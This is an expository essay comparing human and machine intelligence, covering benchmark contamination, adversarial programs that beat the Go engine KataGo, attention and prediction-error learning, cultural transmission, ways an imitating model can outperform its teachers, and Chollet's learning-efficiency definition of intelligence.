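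*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) collects some early measurements of contamination. Audits of question-answering benchmarks found overlaps with training data of more than 45%. A model can't always reproduce text it was trained on, so this doesn't mean that a model had memorised 45% of the answers. But when researchers hid answers in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of subjects, OpenAI's GPT-4 filled them in correctly 57% of the time, well above chance. These figures are for models that are now several generations old, and they don't show how much contamination inflates the scores of current ones.

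Companies also have commercial reasons to want high scores. Branford and Kraft describe how OpenAI paid to create FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and then used it to advertise its o3 model. Neither OpenAI nor the company that built the benchmark disclosed the funding until o3's release, and OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke the promise. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the results for Meta's Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks.

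A developer can get much the same effect without using any test questions, by training a model on many close imitations of them. This is harder to call cheating, since people prepare for exams in the same way, and a model that has practised every common type of programming problem may be very useful to programmers. But its score would then be weak evidence of how well it would do on an uncommon type.

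The choice of questions can also put machines at a disadvantage. Wohnig and colleagues say that the organisers of *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very difficult questions, kept only those that five chosen AI models had all failed. A test made only of questions that five particular professors couldn't answer would make them look ignorant, and it would be unfair to compare their scores with anybody else's. Comparing those five models with others on this exam is unfair for the same reason.

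Wohnig and colleagues recommend running benchmarks more like university entrance exams, with questions that organisers keep secret until the test and replace regularly. This would address memorised answers, but not training on imitations or a test that measures the wrong thing.

A model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. The famous mathematical problems that AI models have now solved are therefore much better evidence of ability than an exam score, which contamination can inflate. The models did learn methods from earlier mathematicians, but human mathematicians also learn this way.

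### Go programs that lose to amateurs

In Go, a high score seems to be good evidence of ability. The rules decide who wins, so the scoring can't be wrong, and memorising old games isn't enough to beat a champion. By 2022 the strongest publicly available Go program, KataGo, was far better than any human player. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes another program, the *adversary*, that was trained to beat KataGo.

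The adversary learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. It won more than 97% of its games at settings where KataGo was superhuman. It also won 72% of a smaller set of games in which KataGo could search up to ten million positions a move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer. Yet the adversary loses to most amateurs.

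Go players capture stones by surrounding them. The adversary lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo has plenty of chances to save its stones but doesn't take them. For most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from records of these games and used it without a computer's help to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The researcher won even after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat almost any opponent. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, says that the trick is simple enough for an amateur to copy.

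Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. A rating list can't represent this circle because it has to rank the three from strongest to weakest.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions where the trap was already under way. KataGo soon stopped losing to the original adversary but still lost to retrained ones. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions and other defences. The table shows how new ring-building adversaries did against each. Search varied between the tests, so the win rates are not strictly comparable.

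| Program | Defence | Search per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Over twice as much practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Practice including newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| Separate version | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |

Another adversary beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games with a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones. Tseng and colleagues also built a Go program on a different kind of neural network to check whether the original design was the cause, and it was also vulnerable to the ring.

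In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these defences, KataGo's developer says they keep failing because rings rarely come up when the program plays itself. It therefore gets little practice with them, and what it has learned about ordinary fights doesn't carry over well enough. Rings also come in a vast number of varieties, with different sizes, contents and arrangements of surrounding stones, and each new adversary finds one that KataGo still misjudges. People find the differences between these attacks slight and can learn to defend against all of them fairly easily.

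The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* drew the conclusion in its title. A less certain commenter wondered whether KataGo had nearly learned the right concepts and only had a bug or two, or whether there would always be another exploit to find. The later experiments suggest there would always be another, at least for rings. The adversary did have an unfair advantage, because it could practise for as long as it needed against an opponent that never changed. A human champion who lost this way would work out what had happened and stop falling for it. But the researcher who copied the trick didn't have this advantage and only needed some old games to study.

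KataGo is still very strong in ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone head start, which the headline of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* doesn't mention. 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, reports that Shin lost the first game badly before winning the other two. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), Shin had five hours for the deciding game while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, and most people in the Go world had still expected KataGo to win. Shin won that game by avoiding fights and holding territory, not by building a trap. A much weaker player who knows the trick can beat KataGo without the head start that even the best player alive apparently needs to beat it by playing well.

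### When the inference holds

We trust tests of people partly because they predict how people will do elsewhere, and we could come to trust tests of machines for the same reason. If high-scoring machines reliably did well at new tasks, their strange methods would hardly matter. Mitchell says benchmark results have repeatedly been poor predictors, but the post gives examples of shortcuts rather than a measured correlation. Wohnig and colleagues similarly say models with superhuman scores in question answering often fail dramatically on unfamiliar kinds of input.

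Microsoft's diagnosis study is some evidence that a higher score does show a greater ability, because the AI's lead on very hard cases carried over to more typical ones, though only within the same simulated format. For many benchmarks, nobody seems to have offered evidence either way.

The further a conclusion goes beyond the test, the more evidence it needs. A calculator that gets 100 multiplications right is better at multiplying than people are, because its general method works on any ordinary multiplication that fits on its display, even one chosen to make it fail. KataGo's victories show that it is better than people at Go as people normally play it, but not that it understands everything a good amateur understands. A proof of an open problem shows that a machine can solve at least one problem that experts had failed to solve, and several such proofs in different fields suggest that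 the success wasn't a fluke. They don't show that the machine would be better than people at noticing irony or running an office.

A higher score is the weakest evidence of greater ability when the ability is broadly named, the questions are old and public, and nobody has tested the machine on altered versions of them. The 2018 claim that machines were better at reading had this kind of weakness, since the test only required copying words from a passage. The evidence would be much stronger if a machine also did well on new passages, questions the text doesn't answer, and questions written to trick it.

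## What human learning consists in

People have to learn to read, play Go or diagnose pneumonia, so comparing them with machines at these tasks partly means comparing two ways of learning. Much of human learning depends on ignoring nearly everything that reaches the senses and adjusting expectations when something is surprising. Training a language model involves versions of both. But these two processes don't obviously explain where new ideas come from, or how a child can learn in a few years arithmetic that took humanity thousands of years to invent.

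### Attention as a filter

A guest at a noisy party can follow one conversation and ignore the rest. Cherry (1953) called this the cocktail party problem in *Some Experiments on the Recognition of Speech* and tried to find out how people do it. Cherry recorded one speaker reading two different passages and mixed the recordings, so that listeners couldn't tell the passages apart by voice or direction. They had to repeat one passage aloud and could replay the tape as often as they liked. They found this very difficult and replayed some phrases 10 or 20 times, but they separated the passages almost completely.

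Listeners seem to have separated the speeches by predicting which words were likely to come next. When Cherry made up two speeches from newspaper clichés such as "the man in the street", listeners could not separate them. They could guess the rest of a cliché from a word or two, but not which cliché came next in the same speech.

The task became easy when Cherry played one passage to each ear through headphones. Listeners could repeat the right-ear passage, but afterwards they could say almost nothing about the left-ear one. They always noticed if a plain tone had replaced the voice, and nearly always noticed a change from a man's voice to a woman's. But they couldn't quote a single word of the passage, and they didn't notice when it switched to German. Some mistook backwards speech for normal speech.

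In *The Role of Auditory Localization in Attention and Memory Span*, Broadbent (1954) played sailors six digits in three pairs, half a second apart, with the two digits of each pair going to different ears at the same moment. If one ear received 7, 3, 4 and the other received 2, 1, 5, the sailors nearly always wrote 734215, giving all the digits from one ear before any from the other. They got 62% of lists right in this way and only 5% in any other order, compared with 93% of ordinary lists, in which both ears received every digit. Sailors who had to write the digits in order of arrival did badly unless the pairs came about two seconds apart. Broadbent concluded that moving attention to the other ear and back takes between one and two seconds, and that people can briefly store what they haven't yet attended to.

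Broadbent later turned this into a general theory, which *Defining the Role of Attention in Hierarchical Auditory Processing* summarises. In this theory, people take in all sounds in parallel until a filter selects one stream by physical features such as pitch, loudness and timing. They process the meaning of only that stream, because they can handle only a limited amount at once.

About a third of listeners hear their own name in the ignored ear, which a filter like this should prevent. Treisman (1960), in *Contextual Cues in Selective Listening*, swapped the two passages between the ears partway through and found that listeners sometimes followed the original passage into the wrong ear for a word or two before returning. They did this more often when the words were easy to predict. Treisman suggested that the filter turns down the ignored sounds instead of blocking them, so a word the listener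 expects can still get through.

According to the review *The cocktail-party problem revisited*, the early experimenters couldn't rule out that attention had wandered. When later researchers repeated the name experiment, the listeners who noticed their names also made more mistakes, or fell further behind, in the seconds afterwards. So their attention had shifted, but something about the name must have drawn it. Brain recordings also show a response to bad grammar in ignored speech within 150 milliseconds, even during a demanding task in the other ear. People therefore process ignored speech further than Broadbent thought, although they remember almost nothing of it.

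### Ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates how much information people filter out, measured in *bits*. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist handles about 10 bits a second.

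Typing might be slow because fingers are slow, so Zheng and Meister also looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. These competitors first study the cube, which has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements. One record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 65 ÷ 5.5, or about 12 bits a second. The colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, so people act on roughly one bit in every hundred million.

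The figure of 10 bits a second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister's examples range from about 5 bits a second for memorising strings of ones and zeros to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. *The restless brain* puts the limit for what people consciously see at 100 bits a second or less. But the gap is so large that a factor of ten hardly matters.

More importantly, *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate counts only what changes the outcome of a task, so it includes which key someone presses but not how hard they press it. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the figure would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks.

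The rate also doesn't measure learning, since a typist can copy a whole page and learn nothing from it. People might also learn a great deal unconsciously, though Zheng and Meister doubt it. They cite kittens that researchers raised among vertical stripes. The kittens saw lines in a range of orientations about 40 degrees wide, instead of the usual 180, and their brains partly adapted. Learning the new range perfectly would take only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. But this calculation covers one simple fact about the kittens' surroundings, and learning to walk presumably takes a good deal more information.

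### What babies choose to watch

Filtering helps people learn only if they keep the right things. For *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed 7- and 8-month-old babies animations of a patterned box that went up and down, sometimes revealing a toy. The toy appeared nearly every time in some animations and rarely in others. The researchers used a statistical model to work out how likely each event was, given what the baby had seen so far. An event with probability *p* under the model had a surprise of −log₂ *p* bits, so a 50% chance corresponds to 1 bit and a 10% chance to about 3.3 bits.

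Babies were most likely to look away when an event was very predictable or very surprising. In the first experiment, they were least likely to look away when an event had about a 42% chance of happening (about 1.25 bits of surprise). The effect was small and only just statistically significant, but it was larger in a second experiment with three boxes. Older children and adults also favour material of medium complexity, according to *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience*.

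This is a sensible way to direct attention, because a learner gains nothing from a completely predictable event or from the unpredictable static on a badly tuned television. A learner who looked only for surprises would keep watching the static.

### Learning from prediction errors

A *prediction error* is the difference between what a learner expected and what happened. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how animals learn from such errors:

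Δ*V* = αβ(λ − Σ*V*)

Here *V* is how strongly a cue, such as a light, predicts a reward, such as food, and Δ*V* is the change in *V* after one trial. The symbol λ is the strongest prediction the reward can support, and Σ*V* is the total prediction from all the cues present. The part in brackets is therefore the prediction error. The numbers α and β set the speed of learning and depend on the cue and the reward.

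Suppose that food always follows a light, with αβ = 0.3 and λ = 1.

| Trial | Prediction before | Error | Change | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.147 | 0.657 |

Each trial removes 30% of the remaining error, so the animal learns quickly at first and then more slowly. After 20 trials the prediction is about 0.999, so the animal has almost nothing left to learn.

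Now suppose a tone starts to accompany the light. The light already predicts the food, so the error is close to zero and the tone gains almost nothing, however often the animal hears it. If the light and tone had appeared together from the start, they would have shared the error and each ended up at 0.5. The psychologist Leon Kamin found this effect of earlier learning in rats and called it *blocking*. He concluded that animals learn only when something surprises them, as *Application of a Prediction Error Theory to Pavlovian Conditioning in an Insect* recounts. Some researchers have had trouble reproducing blocking in rats, but *Kamin Blocking Is Associated with Reduced Medial-Frontal Gyrus Activation* reports that it occurs in animals and people across a variety of tasks.

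The rule also has a stranger implication, which is that a cue's *V* can fall even when food still follows the cue. Suppose the light and the tone are trained separately until each has a *V* of 1, and then presented together with the usual amount of food. The total prediction is 2, so the error is −1, and each cue falls to 0.7 on the first trial. Experimenters have found this effect too, and a theory in which animals just count how often a cue and a reward occur together can't explain it.

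The rule is incomplete, however. It implies that an animal will lose what it has learned if the food stops coming for long enough. But animals often start responding to the old cue again after a rest, so they must have kept some of the original learning.

Some of the best evidence for error correction comes from neurons that release dopamine. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared the firing of these neurons in macaques with the prediction errors in a mathematical model of learning. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* reports that between 55% and 80% of the neurons fired more after an unexpected reward and less when an expected reward failed to arrive. Their firing didn't change when a reward came exactly as expected. As an animal learns, the response moves from the reward to the cue that predicts it, according to *The Dopamine Prediction Error*.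 The Rescorla–Wagner rule can't explain this shift because it updates only once per trial, but later models that update the prediction from moment to moment can.

Researchers then used blocking as a stricter test. A blocked cue creates no expectation, so leaving out the reward after it shouldn't count as an error, while giving a reward should. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that dopamine neurons behave this way. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* notes that artificially stimulating the neurons can undo blocking. This is better evidence than the recordings alone because it shows that the signal can cause learning, not just accompany it.

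Surprise also helps people learn facts. In 2001 the psychologists Brady Butterfield and Janet Metcalfe had people answer general-knowledge questions, rate their confidence, and then see the right answers. On a later test, people were more likely to have corrected errors they had been sure about than errors they had made by guessing. This is unexpected, since confident beliefs ought to be hard to change. In a later experiment, people also had to listen for faint tones while reading the right answers, and they missed more tones after confident errors. So a large error seems to draw attention, which means error correction affects the filter.

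Another, simpler reason may be that people tend to be confident about subjects they know well, and new facts about a familiar subject are easier to remember. But in 2011 Andrew Butler, Lisa Fazio and Elizabeth Marsh found that when people had forgotten a correction after a week, they were more likely to go back to an error if they had been confident about it.

### Popper and Deutsch on conjecture and criticism

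The philosopher Karl Popper thought that most accounts of learning wrongly start with sensory experience. He made fun of what he called the bucket theory of the mind, in which experience pours in through the senses and knowledge collects at the bottom. He once began a lecture by telling physics students to observe carefully and write down what they had observed. They asked what he wanted them to observe, which illustrated his point that people can't observe anything useful without some question or expectation in mind.

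On Popper's account, learning starts with a problem. Someone guesses at a solution, they or other people look for mistakes in the guess, and guesses that survive this criticism lead to new problems. Observations can refute a guess but can't supply one, since any set of observations fits many different theories.

The physicist David Deutsch, who also holds that people can in principle explain anything explicable, develops this account in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He says a good explanation is hard to vary while still explaining what it is meant to explain. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad whenever her daughter has to return to the underworld. The story would work just as well with other gods and another reason for sadness. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, and nobody could replace the tilt so easily. This explanation also implies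 that Australia has summer while Greece has winter.

Popper and Deutsch give errors as central a place as Rescorla and Wagner do, but they describe a different process. The Rescorla–Wagner rule changes how strongly existing cues predict a reward. It has no step in which the learner thinks of a new cue, let alone an explanation such as the tilt of the Earth. It also makes changes only when a prediction fails, whereas people can criticise an idea whose predictions have all come true.

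If a child puts on a coat every morning just before the school bus comes, the coat predicts the bus perfectly. After enough mornings, the coat's associative strength, *V*, is close to 1 and there is almost no error left to correct. But the child can still learn that the coat doesn't make the bus come, either from a sister who points out that the driver can't see it from the depot, or by putting it on at midnight and seeing whether a bus comes.

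Deutsch makes a similar point in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), where he imagines an oracle that can predict the result of any experiment but can't explain any of them. Engineers could ask it whether a spacecraft would explode on launch. If it said yes, they would still have to work out why and come up with a better design.

One reply is that a learner who has to predict enough different things will be pushed towards the right explanation. The coat would fail as a predictor at midnight, at weekends and in other towns. Wide experience does get rid of many bad ideas, but that doesn't explain how the learner thinks of a better one. Training a neural network with many layers does produce internal features that nobody specified, so error correction can create something like new cues. It is less clear whether these ever amount to explanations in Deutsch's sense, and the answer may differ between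 networks.

Popper and Deutsch's account fits science better than it fits learning to ride a bicycle, although Popper thought that even an amoeba learns by trial and the elimination of error. The account also doesn't explain why people's guesses are much better than random ones. There are infinitely many possible guesses, so something must narrow the choice before criticism begins.

### What people are born with

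Learning depends partly on *priors*, meaning whatever learners already know or have built in before they meet a task. In 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water while lights flashed and a clicking noise sounded. Rats that then became ill avoided the flavour afterwards but not the lights and noise. Rats that received electric shocks instead did the reverse. All the cues had been equally good predictors, so error correction alone doesn't explain the difference. Giving the flavour a higher α than the lights doesn't explain it either, because the rats connected the flavour more readily with illness but the lights and noise more readily with shocks. The rats seem to have been predisposed to connect food with illness, which is usually right.

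The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that human babies start with *core knowledge* of objects, places, numbers and other people. In 1983 Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod moving back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. Afterwards the babies looked longer at two short rods than at one long one, which suggests that they had assumed the two visible ends belonged to one object and were surprised to see two. Later researchers found that newborns looked longer at the one long rod, so babies may need a few months of experience before they make this assumption. Kidd and colleagues also point out that inborn interests in faces and speech can't be enough. Evolution is too slow to have prepared babies for most of what they will meet, so they also need general ways of learning.

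### What people learn from each other

Priors can't explain why people can do so much more now than 10,000 years ago, because human genes have changed too little. Most of the difference is cultural. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives an example in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). The Tukanoan people of the Colombian Amazon eat bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide compounds. They scrape, grate and wash it to separate the liquid from the fibre and starch. They boil the liquid to make a drink, but leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, so a clever person who experimented with the recipe would probably drop the other steps. Without those steps, cyanide poisoning would develop over years.

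Individuals cannot correct their own errors here because the effects appear too late for anyone to connect them with the cause. Tukanoans avoid the problem by copying their elders faithfully, whether or not they know why the recipe works.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares this build-up to a ratchet. People copy a technique closely enough to keep it, someone occasionally improves it, and the next generation starts from the improved version. In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Tomasello and colleagues gave a long series of tests to about a hundred two-year-old children and about as many chimpanzees. The two groups did about equally well on tasks involving space, quantities and causes, but the children did far better on social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone else.

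A teacher helps partly by showing a pupil what matters, so that the pupil doesn't have to find it, and by correcting mistakes the pupil would never have noticed. The teacher also teaches ideas that the pupil would almost certainly not have thought of.

The online essay *Limits to Learning* draws a much stronger conclusion from Henrich's work. It argues that the difference in individual intelligence between people and chimpanzees is "small to none", and that people do better only because they imitate so much. For example, hardly anyone would invent counting to a hundred without help, even though it seems easy. European explorers starved in the Arctic because they lacked the knowledge that let Inuit people live there.

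These examples show how much individuals owe to culture, but they don't show that individuals of the two species are equally intelligent. The chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky lived in a human culture but couldn't absorb most of it. The essay partly accepts this, since it says that human brains have adapted to absorb culture quickly. Its conclusion therefore holds only if intelligence doesn't include the ability to learn from others, and it would be odd to exclude that.

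### One person or a whole society

If so much of what people can do is cultural, it isn't obvious that one person is the right comparison for a machine. Someone without books, tools or colleagues is a poor example of human ability. Even Kasparov, who played Deep Blue alone, had learned from generations of earlier players. A language model has trained on the writing of millions of people, so some of its lead over any one person comes from drawing on what many people know, an advantage that good libraries have had for centuries.

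Which humans an AI system should be compared with depends on the claim. A patient who can see either a local doctor or an AI system needs to know how the system compares with that doctor, who will have reference books and the web. An employer deciding whether to replace a worker needs a similar comparison. But someone who says that machines have surpassed human intelligence should compare them with organised groups of people, who can divide up the work and build on each other's results for decades. Modern computer chips, for example, are within human ability even though no single person could design and make one from scratch.

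A machine could beat every individual on a general-knowledge test without knowing anything that society didn't already know. Solving a famous open problem is different because a whole field of mathematicians has already tried to solve it, with access to everything their predecessors wrote.

### How machine training compares

Error correction in animals and in machines is mathematically similar. Suppose we measure how bad a prediction is by *E* = ½(λ − Σ*V*)². The slope of *E* with respect to any one cue's *V* is −(λ − Σ*V*). A step of size αβ down this slope changes *V* by αβ(λ − Σ*V*), which is exactly the Rescorla–Wagner rule. The engineers Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff had published nearly the same rule for simple networks in 1960. Modern training extends the idea to networks with many layers and billions of parameters.

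A language model usually predicts the next piece of text. If the model gave the actual next piece a probability *p*, its error is −log *p*, the same measure of surprise that Kidd and colleagues used for babies.

The filtering is less similar. A baby can look away from a boring toy, but a language model in its main phase of training gets whatever text its developers have chosen. The developers have usually removed duplicates, spam and other material they consider worthless, and the writers had already decided what was worth writing down. The model does learn which earlier words help predict the next one, through a mechanism called attention. But like a pupil whose teacher picks all the books, it doesn't choose what to read, and it needs far more text than a person does.

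Developers also train models by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check. The model proposes solutions, and training reinforces what led to the correct ones. This is closer to Popper's cycle of conjecture and criticism, since the model has to propose a solution before anyone can criticize it. But developers usually choose the problems and decide what counts as a mistake, whereas Popper's scientists do much of this themselves.

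### How an imitator can beat its teachers

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) describes five ways in which a machine trained to predict what people write could surpass them.

The simplest is by removing noise. Suppose eleven people answer a yes-or-no question, each has a 70% chance of being right, and they make their mistakes independently. The chance that at least six are right is

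Σ (from *k* = 6 to 11) C(11, *k*) × 0.7*ᵏ* × 0.3¹¹⁻*ᵏ* ≈ 0.92,

where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of eleven. The majority is therefore right about 92% of the time, even though no member of the group does better than 70%. A machine that learned to give the majority's answer would beat all eleven of its teachers. It would have to give that answer consistently, though. If it imitated people so faithfully that it gave the wrong answer 30% of the time, as they do, it would still score 70%.

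The 92% figure depends heavily on the eleven people making their errors independently. Suppose a common misconception leads all of them to the wrong answer on 20% of the questions. To average 70% overall, they must be right 87.5% of the time on the rest. The majority is then always wrong on the 20% and almost always right on the others, so it scores about 80%. Adding a million more people with the same misconception wouldn't help. If all eleven had copied their answers from one book, the majority would do no better than the book.

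Voting can even make answers less accurate. If each person has only a 40% chance of getting a question right, a majority of eleven independent people is right about 25% of the time. Shared errors are a serious problem for a machine that learns from human writing, because people learn so much by copying each other, and copying preserves superstitions as well as useful knowledge like the manioc recipe.

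A machine can also gain from *specialisation*, because people mostly write about what they know. Suppose a hydrologist answers 90% of questions about water correctly and 50% of questions about insects, and an entomologist does the reverse. Each scores 70% on a test with equal numbers of both. A machine that learned to answer water questions like the hydrologist and insect questions like the entomologist would score 90%. Cunningham adds that such a machine would also answer questions about astrology like an astrologer. When prompted to describe people born under Virgo, GPT-4 listed their supposed traits as if they were facts.

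*Interpolation* means combining what different people know to answer a question that none of them could answer alone. In a simplified version of Cunningham's mathematical example, Anna knows that soup, bread and tea cost £12 together and £10 without the tea. Ben knows that they cost £12 together and £9 without the bread. Neither can tell what the soup costs, but a machine that has learned from both can work out that the tea is £2 and the bread £3, which leaves £7 for the soup.

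Better *priors* could let a machine find patterns in people's observations that the observers missed. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* gives the example of Tycho Brahe, an astronomer who recorded the positions of the planets in the late 1500s without discovering the laws of their motion. A machine that had to predict what Brahe would write down next would do better if it worked out how Mars moves. It would then know something about Mars that Brahe didn't, even though it was trained only to predict his notes. The text notes that this shows only what is possible in principle, and that language models trained on orbits have failed to apply Newton's laws.

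How people phrase the request would also matter. Cunningham suggests that a machine with better priors might answer the question "Where will Venus be on 16 June?" as a person would, mistakes included. It might do better if asked to complete a record of where someone observed Venus that day.

The last mechanism uses *tacit knowledge*, which people have but can't put into words. Many people can recognise a good summary, a persuasive argument or a beautiful picture without being able to produce one. A machine can learn to predict their judgments and then search for something they will rate highly. In one experiment, people preferred summaries from a model trained on human ratings to human-written ones 70% of the time. Cunningham cautions that the writers may have been working to different criteria from the raters.

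Imitation can also leave a machine worse than its teachers. If people write down only some of what they have observed, the machine has less information than they did. If the hydrologist and the entomologist both write about everything, the machine may average their opinions and do worse than each of them in their own field. Small mistakes can add up when a machine imitates a long series of actions. A slight error takes it into a situation its teachers never faced, so it has no example to follow and is more likely to make another error.

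Removing noise and combining specialists can be enough for a machine to beat the average person, the average of everyone's answers, and the best individual overall. Cunningham also defines a harder standard, in which the machine must beat whichever person does best on each question. To do that, it would need interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge. In 2023 Cunningham knew of no clear example of a question that a language model could answer accurately and no human could. AI models have since solved open mathematical problems, so some have met this standard on at least some questions. It is hard to tell how much of this came from imitation, because developers now also reward models for right answers.

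A machine that learns from results doesn't need teachers who are better than it is. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself and became stronger than AlphaGo. This worked because the rules of Go determine who has won, and a program can play as many games as its developers have the computing power to run. *Limits to Learning* points out that unlimited practice of this kind isn't possible in most of the world. Someone testing a manioc recipe, for example, might have to wait years for the result.

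## Learning efficiency as the benchmark

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself. A person who plays ten games a day for twenty years plays about 73,000. If a person and a machine with these histories had the same rating, they would be equal by the standard of task performance, but the person would rank higher by the standard of *learning efficiency*, having needed about one six-hundredth of the practice.

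François Chollet, the creator of the ARC-AGI puzzles, makes the best-known case for this standard in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that developers can bring a system to almost any level of skill by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge. A high score may then reflect what the developers supplied more than the system's ability to learn. People can't acquire skill this way so easily. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have been fairly good at learning it.

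### Chollet's definition

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is

*I* = average over tasks of [ *w* × *θ* × Σ *q* × *G* / (*P* + *E*) ].

The average covers a *scope*, the set of tasks on which we want to compare learners. Chollet suggests choosing tasks that matter to people. Each task has a weight *w* for how much we value it, and *θ* is the level of skill that counts as having learned it. The sum covers every course of training that gets the learner to that level, and *q* is the probability of each one. A learner that reaches *θ* only half the time therefore gets about half the credit.

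The other three terms depend on the shortest computer program that could do the task well enough. Suppose this program is 1,000 bits long. The *priors*, *P*, are the share of it that the learner has before training starts. If what the learner already has would let someone write the program in 400 more bits, *P* is 0.6. Irrelevant knowledge doesn't count, so knowing the capital of France doesn't change *P* for chess.

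*Experience*, *E*, is the relevant new information a learner receives in training. If the lessons supply 300 of the missing bits, *E* is 0.3. Repeating a lesson adds nothing once the learner has absorbed it. But if a slow learner fails to absorb a lesson, the lesson counts again when it is repeated, so *E* can rise above 1.

*Generalisation difficulty*, *G*, measures how far the test goes beyond the practice. It is the share of the test solution that the learner would still have to find, given its priors and the simplest program that gets everything right in practice. If 200 bits of a 1,000-bit solution remain, *G* is 0.2. If the practice covered everything in the test, *G* is zero and the task adds nothing to the learner's measured intelligence, however well the learner scores.

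With these numbers, the fraction is 0.2 ÷ (0.6 + 0.3), or about 0.22. A learner that reached the same skill with half the experience would get 0.27.

Nobody can calculate actual values for this formula, because no general method can find the length of the shortest program or reliably approximate it. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, adds that the result depends on the programming language. Suppose *G* is 1/100 in one language, and switching to another adds a million bits to both of the lengths being compared. *G* then becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1, so a task that needed hardly any generalisation now seems to depend almost entirely on it.

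Gurevich also doubts that efficient learning covers everything we mean by intelligence, and quotes the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who asks what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to. Chollet didn't claim to have found the only correct definition and mainly wanted to give researchers a better target. The formula is still useful as a list of what a fair comparison between learners must account for.

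### Two chess players with the same rating

Suppose two chess programs have the same rating, but program A practised on ten million games and program B on ten thousand. B isn't a thousand times as intelligent, because *E* measures new information and A probably learned very little from most of its games. Say both programs have *P* = 0.2 and *G* = 0.3, and *E* is 5 for A, which needed the same lessons many times, and 0.5 for B. Dividing *G* by *P* + *E* gives about 0.06 for A (0.3 ÷ 5.2) and about 0.43 for B (0.3 ÷ 0.7), so B is about seven times as efficient.

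Suppose that B's makers had hired grandmasters to write its opening moves and evaluation rules, as Deep Blue's did. B starts with most of the solution, so *P* might be 0.9, *E* 0.1 and *G* only 0.05. Its score is 0.05 ÷ 1 = 0.05, slightly less than A's. B plays as many practice games as before, but people did most of its learning for it.

Someone who can't see inside the programs could still tell these cases apart by giving both a new task, such as chess with the back-row pieces shuffled, and little time to practise. If B is a good learner, it should be well ahead of A after a hundred games. If it depends on what the grandmasters wrote, the opening moves it learned from them will be useless.

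Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, described a human version of this case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. One student practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever expects the second student to have the better career, though their contest results wouldn't reveal this difference. He thinks today's models are like the first student, but even more so.

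### Words heard and words read

Children have heard about 50 million words by the age of five, when their grammar is close to an adult's, according to research cited in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. A *token* is a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, so this is roughly 25 trillion words, or 500,000 times what a five-year-old has heard. A child would need 2.5 million years to hear that many words at the same rate.

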